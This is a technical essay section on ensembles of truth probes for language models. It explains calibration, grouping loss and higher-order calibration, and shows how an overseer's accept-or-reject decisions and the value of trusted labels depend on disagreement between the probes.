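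Good calibration does not imply that the probability for any individual claim is right, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, imagine a classifier that gives a group of patients a cancer risk of 0.6, and 60% of them do have cancer. But it could be that everyone in one half of the group has cancer and only 20% of the other half do. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) similarly warns that a probe predicting whether a language model will answer correctly can be overconfident in one language and underconfident in another, and that the two errors partly cancel in the overall figure.

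### Three calibrated ensembles

Three hypothetical two-probe ensembles all return an average of 0.5 for each of 1,000 claims, 500 of which are true. In the ignorant ensemble, both probes return 0.5 for every claim, and neither output carries information about whether the claim is true. In the informed ensemble, one probe returns 0.95 and the other 0.05 for each claim. Which probe returns 0.95 varies by claim, and the first probe is right 95% of the time. In the guessing ensemble, the probes disagree in the same way, but each is right half the time.

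| Ensemble | Members' outputs | Claims the first member gets right | Claims the second member gets right | Expected-entropy term (bits) | Disagreement term (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignorant | 0.5 and 0.5 | – | – | 1 | 0 |
| Informed | 0.95 and 0.05 | 950 | 50 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Guessing | 0.95 and 0.05 | 500 | 500 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

All three ensembles have the same reliability diagram, a single point at (0.5, 0.5), on the diagonal. The disagreement term distinguishes the ignorant ensemble from the other two, but not the informed ensemble from the guessing one, because the members of those two return the same numbers.

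A reliability diagram for each member distinguishes the informed ensemble from the guessing one. In the informed ensemble, the first member returns 0.95 for 500 claims, and 475 of these are true, so its points lie on the diagonal. The second member also returns 0.95 for 500 claims, but only 25 of those are true. In the guessing ensemble, half the claims are true wherever either member returns 0.95. These diagrams require trusted labels, but a researcher who stored each member's outputs can reuse the labels from the calibration check on the average.

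The second member of the informed ensemble may still be accurate on other claims, because these are only the ones on which the two members contradict each other. For example, it could be a probe for popular belief, and these claims could be mostly misconceptions and their denials. A reversed copy of the first member would give nearly the same figures, but its errors on easy claims would identify it.

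Under a proper scoring rule, a classifier's expected loss is the sum of a calibration loss, a grouping loss and an irreducible loss. The grouping loss arises when inputs with different true probabilities receive the same output, so a calibrated classifier can still have one. To detect it, Perez-Lebel and colleagues split the inputs that receive the same output into regions and compare the fraction of positive labels in each region. This requires only one label per input, but it gives a lower bound on the grouping loss because it misses differences within a region.

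In all three ensembles, the averaged output has a logarithmic loss of 1 bit per claim. One way to split the 1,000 claims is by the members' outputs. In the informed ensemble, 95% of the claims that the first member rates at 0.95 are true, compared with 5% of the rest. The split therefore reveals 0.71 bits of grouping loss, equal to the disagreement term. In the guessing ensemble, half the claims on each side of the split are true, so the split reveals no grouping loss, even though the disagreement term is again 0.71 bits.

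Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, use the same comparison to resolve disagreements between models. They take a large set of cases on which one model's predictions are clearly higher than another's and measure how often the outcome occurs there. The measured frequency can't be close to both models' predictions, so it refutes at least one model. They shift a refuted model's predictions on those cases until their mean matches the measured frequency, and repeat until the two models agree almost everywhere.

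In the informed ensemble, this procedure refutes the second member, and after the correction both members return 0.95 or 0.05 together. In the guessing ensemble, it refutes both members, and the corrected probes return 0.5 for everything, which makes the ensemble the same as the ignorant one. All 0.71 bits of the guessing ensemble's disagreement came from unjustified confidence.

### Predicting a distribution over probabilities

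Ahdritz and colleagues, whose X-ray example introduced the two meanings of 0.5, propose a condition called higher-order calibration that would make the two terms correct. Calibration of the average is not enough to do this.

An ordinary classifier returns one probability for each input, while a higher-order predictor returns a distribution over probabilities. For an ambiguous X-ray, it might put all its weight on 0.5, and for a scan that clearly shows one of two diagnoses, it might put half its weight on 0 and half on 1. Any ensemble of M members is a higher-order predictor, because its members' outputs, each with weight 1/M, form such a distribution.

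All the inputs for which the predictor returns the same distribution form a group. Each input in the group has its own true probability, and these true probabilities also form a distribution. The predictor is higher-order calibrated if, in every such group, the predicted distribution equals the distribution of true probabilities.

The expected-entropy term is the mean entropy over the predicted distribution. If that distribution matches the distribution of true probabilities in the group, the term equals the mean entropy of those probabilities, which is the real aleatoric uncertainty. For the same reason, the disagreement term equals the mean KL divergence of the true probabilities from their average. Unlike the Bayesian reading, this argument doesn't assume that the model class contains the truth or that the inference is accurate. But both results are averages over a group of inputs that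 the predictor treats alike, so they can be wrong for any single input.

Nobody observes true probabilities directly, and a single label per scan can't distinguish ambiguous scans from clear-cut ones. A second, independent label for each scan, such as another doctor's opinion, makes the difference visible:

| True probabilities in the group | Positive labels | Pairs with two positives | Pairs with two negatives | Pairs that differ |
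| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Half 0.8, half 0.2 | 50% | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| Half 0.95, half 0.05 | 50% | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Half 1, half 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

If an input's true probability is q, its two labels differ with probability 2q(1 − q). Doubling the rate at which labels differ therefore gives the mean of 4q(1 − q). This variance-based measure of uncertainty runs from 0 to 1, like entropy in bits. It is 0.64 for the row with 0.8 and 0.2. In the ensemble with those outputs, the members' own uncertainty also made up 64% of the total variance.

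Ahdritz and colleagues call k independent labels for one input a snapshot and record the share of each label. With two yes-or-no labels, the share of positives is 0, 0.5 or 1. A predictor is k-th order calibrated if its predicted distribution of snapshots matches the actual one in each group of inputs. Ordinary calibration is the case k = 1. The gap between k-th order and full higher-order calibration shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

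Two labels per input are enough for the variance version, because it depends only on the means of q and q². Entropy also depends on higher powers of q. Under the theory, the number of labels needed per input to estimate entropy with an error of at most ε grows in proportion to (1/ε)^1.39, so halving the error takes about 2.6 times as many labels. Ahdritz and colleagues recommend the variance version for most purposes.

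Their bound on the number of inputs is conservative. Even the variance version requires about 74,000 pairs of labels in each group for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. Counting how often the two labels differ needs only about 740 pairs for the same precision, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sample proportions.

### Images with fifty labels each

A researcher can achieve k-th order calibration by training a model to predict whole snapshots, or by adjusting an ordinary classifier without retraining it. In the second method, the researcher groups inputs by the classifier's output, collects k labels per input for a sample from each group, and replaces the group's prediction with the shares observed in that sample.

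Ahdritz and colleagues tested the second method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten categories, each with at least 50 human labels. They treated the share of a photograph's labels that went to each category as that category's true probability. They trained a network on other images with one label each, then used half of CIFAR-10H to correct its predictions and the other half for testing. They sorted the images into 100 groups by predicted category and confidence, then measured how far the estimated aleatoric uncertainty was from the true average in each group.

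| Method | Mean error of the aleatoric estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.308 |
| Correction with 1 label per image | 0.501 |
| Correction with 2 labels per image | 0.307 |
| Correction with 5 labels per image | 0.158 |
| Correction with 10 labels per image | 0.088 |
| Correction with 50 labels per image | 0.026 |

The ensemble did about as well as the correction with two labels per image, although it had no repeated labels. More labels gave much better estimates, while accuracy stayed at 91%. The images with the highest ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty mostly showed objects at odd angles or in close-up, which people still found easy to name.

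The absolute size of the errors is puzzling. Ahdritz and colleagues report a mean true entropy of 0.17 for these images, so estimating zero for every image should have given an error of 0.17, well below the ensemble's. The two figures may use different units or averages. A second experiment, on photographs of faces, each with ten labels for its expression, doesn't have this problem. The mean entropy there was 0.6, and the error fell from 0.615 with one label to 0.349 with two and 0.041 with ten.

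### A second label for a claim is a copy of the first

The guarantee relies on labels that can vary, as they do for a scan that two doctors may disagree about. Trusted labels for a statement such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" will all be the same, so the guarantee is less suited to an ensemble of truth probes than it appears.

Ahdritz and colleagues discuss a related limit. Some outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers, happen only once, so there is no second label to collect. Roth and colleagues give an example about rain. The probability of rain might be one half every day, or someone might have picked the rainy days at random before time began, so that every day's probability is 0 or 1. The record of rain would look the same in both cases. For claims with a settled truth value, we already know that the second case applies, since the correct probability given all the facts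 is always 0 or 1.

That makes the guarantee easy to satisfy and nearly useless. If an ensemble's average is 0.5 on each of 1,000 claims and 500 of them are true, the true probability is 1 for half the claims and 0 for the other half. A higher-order calibrated ensemble would have to return that mixture, with an expected-entropy term of zero and a disagreement term of 1 bit. The same answer is correct for the ignorant, informed and guessing ensembles. The correct disagreement term always equals total uncertainty, which anyone can calculate from a calibrated average.

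A correct expected-entropy term wouldn't show that a probe is accurate either. The correct value is now zero, and a probe that gives the wrong answer to every claim with full confidence also has an expected entropy of zero.

### What "aleatoric" could refer to instead

To separate the two kinds of doubt usefully, a researcher has to choose something other than the claim's truth value that varies between draws. At least three choices are possible, and each requires different data.

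| What varies | Data to collect | What the expected-entropy term would measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truth among claims that look alike to the probe | Trusted labels for many claims in each small region of activation space | How poorly the activations separate true claims from false ones |
| Opinions among human judges | Several independent judgements of each claim | How much people disagree about a claim |
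| The language model's own answers | Many sampled answers to each claim, or the model's probability for "true" | How unsure the language model is |

The first option treats the activation vector, rather than the claim, as the input, so the label can vary given the input. On this reading, the correct division of uncertainty differs between the informed and guessing ensembles. Suppose that nothing in the activations beyond the members' outputs helps to predict truth. In the informed ensemble, the true probabilities are then 0.95 for half the claims and 0.05 for the other half, which matches the mixture that its members return. The ensemble is therefore higher-order calibrated, and its expected entropy and disagreement are both correct. In the guessing ensemble, the true probability is 0.5 for every claim, so the correct division is 1 bit of expected entropy and no disagreement.

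That supposition is hard to check because exact repeats of a vector with thousands of coordinates are rare, so the researcher has to decide which claims count as alike. If clustering the ignorant ensemble's 1,000 claims by their activations produces two groups of 500, one with 80% true claims and the other with 20%, then at least 0.28 bits of the doubt could have been removed, and at most 0.72 bits are aleatoric for that layer. Splitting the clusters further can lower the aleatoric figure but not raise it. With one claim per cluster, it would be zero whatever the activations contained, because every cluster would be 100% true or 100% false. Perez-Lebel and colleagues correct their estimates for this kind of bias, but a researcher still has to choose the regions. Roth and colleagues describe the same difficulty in life insurance, where a person belongs to many groups with different death rates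 and it is unclear which rate applies to her.

Repeated labels are easy to get from human judges, and the method that worked on photographs would apply directly. Ahdritz and colleagues define the true probability in their X-ray example over doctors' opinions. But an ensemble calibrated this way predicts what people will say, including their shared misconceptions. The labels also have to be independent, which they aren't if the judges looked up the same web page. Defining the probability over people's opinions suits questions about usage, such as whether an olive is a fruit, and could extend to statements with no truth value.

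Labels from the language model itself are the easiest to get. Ahdritz and colleagues mention that when a small model learns from a large one, the large model can supply as many labels as the researcher wants. The language model being probed can do the same, and its probability for "true" gives the same information as an unlimited number of sampled labels. But the resulting guarantee is about the model's answers, and researchers use truth probes because those answers may not reflect what the activations contain. The probabilities also depend on the prompt.

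Only the first of the three readings keeps truth as the target, and it is also the only one that needs large numbers of trusted labels.

### A larger model in place of repeated labels

Before the work on higher-order calibration, Gustaf Ahdritz and a different group of co-authors tried a substitute for repeated labels. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger language model as a stand-in for the truth in next-token prediction. The text "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, so a model that is unsure of the next word lacks knowledge. "Vänern is" can continue in many ways, and no amount of knowledge would settle which one comes next.

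The researchers found tokens on which a small model was uncertain, for instance with an entropy between 2 and 3 bits, and ran the same text through a larger model. If the larger model's entropy was close to zero, they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. If it was as high as the small model's, they labelled the uncertainty aleatoric. They then trained linear probes to predict these labels from the small model's activations alone. The text came from Wikipedia articles newer than the models' training data, and the researchers balanced the two classes so that the probes could not infer the label from the preceding token.

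With LLaMA 7B as the small model and LLaMA 65B as the large one, a probe had an AUROC of 0.93. The probe was right 85% of the time, compared with 55% for the best threshold on the small model's entropy. Without retraining, the probe had an AUROC of 0.88 on text from question-and-answer forums and 0.79 on computer code. These figures exclude tokens on which the large model's entropy was intermediate. When the researchers included those tokens and used 1 bit as the boundary, accuracy fell to about 75%.

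A second method does not need a larger model once it is in use. It shows the small model a copy of the text completed with one of the model's own guesses, then has it continue the original text again. The idea is that the model will copy the guess if it lacks a fact, but not if it knows that many continuations are possible. This method reached an AUROC of about 0.7 with LLaMA 7B but was close to chance with the Pythia models.

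The approach could transfer to truth probes fairly directly. If an ensemble on a small model averages 0.5 for a claim and a larger model is confident about it, the doubt is probably epistemic. If the larger model is also uncertain, that is much weaker evidence that the doubt is aleatoric. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues describe their high-entropy class as a catch-all that also includes tokens on which both models lack knowledge. Claims with a settled truth value would land in this class mainly for that reason, so the "aleatoric" label would mostly mark facts that the larger model hasn't learned either, and a better large model would leave fewer claims in the class.

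Memorisation causes errors in the other direction. If the larger model was trained on a passage, it may be certain of a word that nobody could have predicted, and the method then labels the small model's uncertainty epistemic. The researchers also tried to build a test with known answers from Wikidata, a public database of facts, by pairing questions that have one answer with questions that have many. They could not make the set varied enough, so the labels still lack an independent check.

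The larger model's confidence is also not evidence that its answer is true. Suppose a researcher uses its answers in place of trusted labels to identify the reliable member of the informed ensemble. If the larger model answers correctly, the first member will match about 95% of its answers. But if the 1,000 claims are misconceptions that the larger model labels true, the second member will match its answers instead, and the researcher will keep the wrong probe.

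## One hundred claims scored 0.5: what changes in the decision

Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty is useful only if it can change a decision. Suppose an overseer must accept or reject each claim in two batches of 100. She gains 1 point for each true claim she accepts, loses 1 point for each false claim she accepts, and gets nothing for claims she rejects. The ensemble's average output is 0.5 for every claim in both batches.

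In batch A, every member returns 0.5 for every claim. We also assume that the claims are independent, which doesn't follow from the scores. If all 100 claims came from one document that was either reliable or invented, the probes could still return 0.5 for every claim, but the claims would mostly be true together or false together.

In batch B, the ensemble has two probes, one for each of two candidate truth features. The first gives all 100 claims a probability of 0.95, and the second gives them all 0.05. Assume for now that exactly one candidate feature represents truth, that the two are equally likely to do so, and that the right probe's probabilities are correct. The claims are independent once we know which probe is right.

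### The case for the plain average

If the overseer decides on one claim, once, her expected payoff from accepting it is

p̄ − (1 − p̄) = 2p̄ − 1

The overseer gains 1 with probability p̄ and loses 1 otherwise, so her expected payoff and her risk both depend only on the average of the members' outputs. Even a very cautious overseer would learn nothing useful from the disagreement term.

The same argument applies to a batch of claims, because the expected payoff of the batch is the sum of the expected payoffs of its claims, however strongly the claims depend on each other. An overseer who cares only about the expected total and learns nothing between decisions can decide on all 100 claims from their average scores alone.

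Research on opinion pooling, which studies how to combine several people's probabilities, also supports using the average. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) describes a theorem about groups whose members agree on the payoffs but not on the probabilities. Only a weighted average of the members' probabilities is guaranteed never to favour an option when every member expects another to do better. A second theorem shows that if the pooled probabilities are not a weighted average, there is an alternative that every member expects to be more accurate. Neither theorem determines the weights.

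### Errors that stand or fall together

If the overseer accepts all of either batch, her expected payoff is 0. In batch A, each claim adds 1 to the variance of her total payoff, so the variance is 100 and the standard deviation is 10.

In batch B, the mean payoff per claim is 0.9 if the first probe is right and −0.9 if the second is. The payoffs of any two claims therefore have a correlation of 0.9² = 0.81, and the variance of the total is

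100 + 100 × 99 × 0.81 = 8,119

The standard deviation is about 90, and the total will be close to either +90 or −90. The overseer has a 49% chance of losing 80 points or more, whereas in batch A the chance of losing 30 or more is below 0.2%. The correlation of 0.81 equals disagreement's share of the variance, because the two probes differ in the same direction on every claim.

An overseer who cares only about the expected total is still indifferent between the batches. One who must avoid losing 50 points can safely accept batch A but not batch B, and she can't tell them apart from their averages.

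*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two coins. One is fair, and the other always lands on the same side, but nobody knows which side. Both have a 50% chance of heads on one toss, but the chance of two heads in two tosses is 25% with the fair coin and 50% with the other. A prediction like this, for several outcomes together, is called a joint prediction. In batch B, the joint probability that two given claims are both true is ½(0.95² + 0.05²), or 45%, compared with 25% in batch A. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) stresses that outcomes can be independent given the true state of the world and still be linked for someone who doesn't know that state.

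The overseer can't detect such links from each claim's disagreement term alone. Suppose the first probe returns 0.95 for 50 claims and 0.05 for the other 50, and the second probe does the reverse. Every claim still has an average of 0.5 and a disagreement of 0.71 bits. But about half the claims are true whichever probe is right, and the standard deviation of the total is 4.4, less than half of batch A's. To calculate the risk, the overseer needs each probe's outputs across the whole batch.

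Wen and colleagues give an example in which the expected payoff changes too. A service recommends two films and succeeds if the customer enjoys at least one, but it doesn't know which of two types of customer it is serving. Two of the films each have a 62% chance of being enjoyed, and recommending both fails more than 10% of the time. Two others each have a 50% chance, because each suits a different type of customer perfectly and the other type not at all, so recommending both almost never fails.

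An ensemble does not automatically make good joint predictions. Osband and colleagues tested several methods on artificial classification problems with two-dimensional inputs. An ensemble of networks had almost the same error as a single network, both when predicting one label at a time and when predicting ten together, where the errors were 1.36 and 1.37. Adding a fixed random function to each member's output, along with some other changes, lowered the ensemble's ten-label error to 1.02. In a separate test with repeated decisions, performance correlated strongly with the error on joint predictions but not significantly with the error on single ones. The ensemble members were refits of one target, so the result does not apply directly to probes for different candidates, but it suggests that refits can understate how much their errors are linked.

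### What a trusted label is worth

Suppose the overseer can get a trusted label for one claim before she decides. In batch A, the label settles that claim and gives no information about the other 99. In batch B, the label is also evidence about which probe is right. The first probe gave the claim a 0.95 probability of being true and the second gave it 0.05, so a "true" label shifts the odds in favour of the first probe by a factor of 0.95/0.05 = 19. Two "true" labels shift the odds by a factor of 19² = 361, while one "true" and one "false" label cancel out.

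If one claim in batch B is labeled "true", the average for each remaining claim rises from 0.5 to 0.905, and the overseer should accept them all. If it is labeled "false", the average falls to 0.095, and she should reject them all.

| Trusted labels | Expected payoff in batch A | Expected payoff in batch B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 40.7 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 44.5 |

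The first label is worth about 80 times as much in batch B as in batch A. The second label adds almost nothing, because it either confirms the decision or brings the odds back to even, which makes accepting and rejecting equally good. If the odds are even, a third label breaks the tie.

She may not need to buy a label if she finds out whether a claim was true after accepting it. She can accept one claim from batch B, with an expected loss of zero, and use the result to decide whether to accept the other 99. Osband and colleagues recommend the same strategy to someone who wants as many heads as possible. They suggest tossing the coin with the unknown side first, then deciding whether to keep it or switch to the fair one.

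An overseer who uses the disagreement term to choose which claims to label will correctly choose from batch B, where the term is 0.71 bits per claim, rather than batch A, where it is 0. But every label in batch B helps answer the same question, which candidate is right, so after one label the disagreement on each remaining claim drops to 0.17 bits. If she picked the ten claims with the highest disagreement all at once, she might expect 7.1 bits of information about the candidates, but there is only 1 bit to learn. She should recalculate the term after each label.

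The term also measures information rather than payoff. If the two probes contradicted each other on one claim and agreed on the other 99, their disagreement on that claim would still be 0.71 bits. But its label would be worth only 0.5 points, because knowing it would not change the decision on any other claim.

All of this assumes that one of the candidates is truth. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris, 2026) proves that the disagreement term vanishes as data accumulates, provided that the model can represent the true process. In batch B the term can shrink without that condition, because any odd number of labels leaves one probe ahead by at least 19 to 1, even if both are uninformative. The overseer should therefore also check how often the leading probe is wrong, which should be about one label in twenty if its probabilities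 are correct.

If the probes are overconfident, the factor of 19 is too large. Suppose they return 0.95 and 0.05, but the correct probe is right only 70% of the time. The factor should then be 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and two matching labels shift the odds by 5.4 instead of 361. To reach 361, the overseer would need about seven more labels favoring one probe than favoring the other. The first label is worth 8.4 points instead of 40.6, and the standard deviation of the batch is 41 instead of 90.

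Doubling every logit turns 0.95 into 0.997 and the factor of 19 into 361, so one label counts as much as two did before. Such scaling lowers the loss in contrast-consistent search. An overseer who treats the scaled outputs as calibrated probabilities will stop buying labels too early, so she should check each member's calibration first.

### Average, lowest member or interval

An overseer who doesn't see every probe's output relies on a summary for each claim. The table compares three summaries, which are the average probability, the lowest probability, and the interval from the lowest to the highest. It also includes a batch on which all probes return 0.05, and an ensemble in which nine good probes return 0.95 and one bad probe returns 0.01.

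| Report | Batch A | Batch B | All at 0.05 | Nine at 0.95, one at 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Lowest member | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Interval | 0.5 only | 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.05 only | 0.01 to 0.95 |

**The average** preserves the expected payoff of each claim. One bad probe lowers the average only from 0.95 to 0.86, which leaves the decision unchanged. But the average can't distinguish batch A from batch B, and it shifts if one candidate has more copies in the ensemble than the other. Unequal numbers of copies don't affect the other two reports.

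Averaging the members' joint predictions, instead of averaging claim by claim, avoids the loss. The claims are independent under each probe's probabilities but not under the average of their joint predictions, as the 45% for two true claims shows. Elkin and Pettigrew count this dependence as a fault of averaging. In their example, Bill and Sue agree that a coin toss and the weather are independent, and average their probabilities. A bookmaker then buys four bets from them for $947.50 in total, one of which is certain to pay out $1,000. Bill and Sue lose because they price two of the bets from their averaged joint probabilities and the other two by multiplying separate averages. In batch B, the dependence is correct because the truth of one claim is evidence about the others, so multiplying separate averages would be the mistake.

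Averaging the probes' logits, known as geometric pooling, removes the dependence between claims. For any combination of truth values in batch B, the two probes' joint probabilities multiply to 0.0475¹⁰⁰, so geometric pooling makes every combination equally likely. Batch B then has the same distribution as batch A, with a standard deviation of 10, and labeling one claim gives no information about the others.

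**The lowest member** protects against the worst case. The second probe gives accepting all of batch B an expected payoff of −90, so an overseer who compares options by their worst expected payoff rejects the batch. Elkin and Pettigrew defend a related principle for bets, which is never to pay a price that any member considers too high. In their example, one member of a couple would pay the full $9,999 for a used car, but the other would pay only $6,000. They settle on $8,000 and then learn that the car is worth at most $6,000. The example favours caution partly because the pessimist is right. If the first probe is right about batch B, rejecting it gives up about 90 points.

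Reporting the lowest probability also hides the value of a label. That probability is 0.05 both in batch B and when all members return 0.05, but the first label is worth 40.6 points in batch B and only 0.05 points in the second case. A single bad probe can also control the result, as in the last column, where it makes the overseer reject claims that nine good probes rate at 0.95.

**The interval** separates all four cases. It also suggests a simple rule, which is to accept a claim if the whole interval is above 0.5, reject it if the whole interval is below, and otherwise consider buying a label. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, Stewart and Ojea Quintana argue that a group's opinion need not be a single probability. They propose reporting the set of all weighted averages of the members' probabilities, which for one claim is the interval. On their view, people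 who disagree can share this set as common ground while suspending judgement on which weights are right.

When the members' probabilities are pooled into a set, updating every member on new evidence and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, by Stewart and Ojea Quintana, shows that this holds for several kinds of updating and concludes that no method that returns a single probability is as versatile.

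In batch B, however, the property is a drawback. Each probe treats the claims as independent, so a label on one claim doesn't change its output for the others. After 50 labels, all "true", the interval for the next claim would still run from 0.05 to 0.95. An average with weights updated by Bayes' rule would be almost exactly 0.95. Elkin and Pettigrew make a similar point in defence of averaging. They describe two people who are equally expert on horse racing, one confident that a certain horse won yesterday and the other doubtful. When they learn that it did win, the first should get more weight in a forecast of today's race. To use an interval in batch B, the overseer would need an extra rule, such as dropping any probe that has predicted the labels much worse than the best one.

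The interval also includes values that no member supports. Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, object to this with the example of a die that lands on 1 with a probability of either 1/12 or 3/12. They accept that any odds in between are reasonable for a single bet, but argue that in the long run only one of the two extremes breaks even and all other odds lose. (The loss is certain only if the other bettor knows which way the die is biased and can choose sides.) Similarly, the interval for batch B contains 0.5, although it is very unlikely that about half of the 100 claims are true. Kyburg and Pittarelli would keep the separate probabilities without filling the gap between them.

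One badly overconfident probe can make the interval nearly useless. Elkin and Pettigrew warn of the same effect in a group of experts, where one expert with an extreme view could stretch the group's interval to something like 0.01 to 0.99. They add that these methods have no settled way to give that expert less weight.

A bad probe is easier to find in the full table of outputs than in any of the three reports. Kyburg and Pittarelli describe a man who asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. Their probabilities for New Jersey are 0.85 and 0.9, so they look about equally sensible on that question alone. But the second professor is certain that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. An overseer can similarly use easy claims to find a bad probe, as long as she still knows which probe gave which answer.
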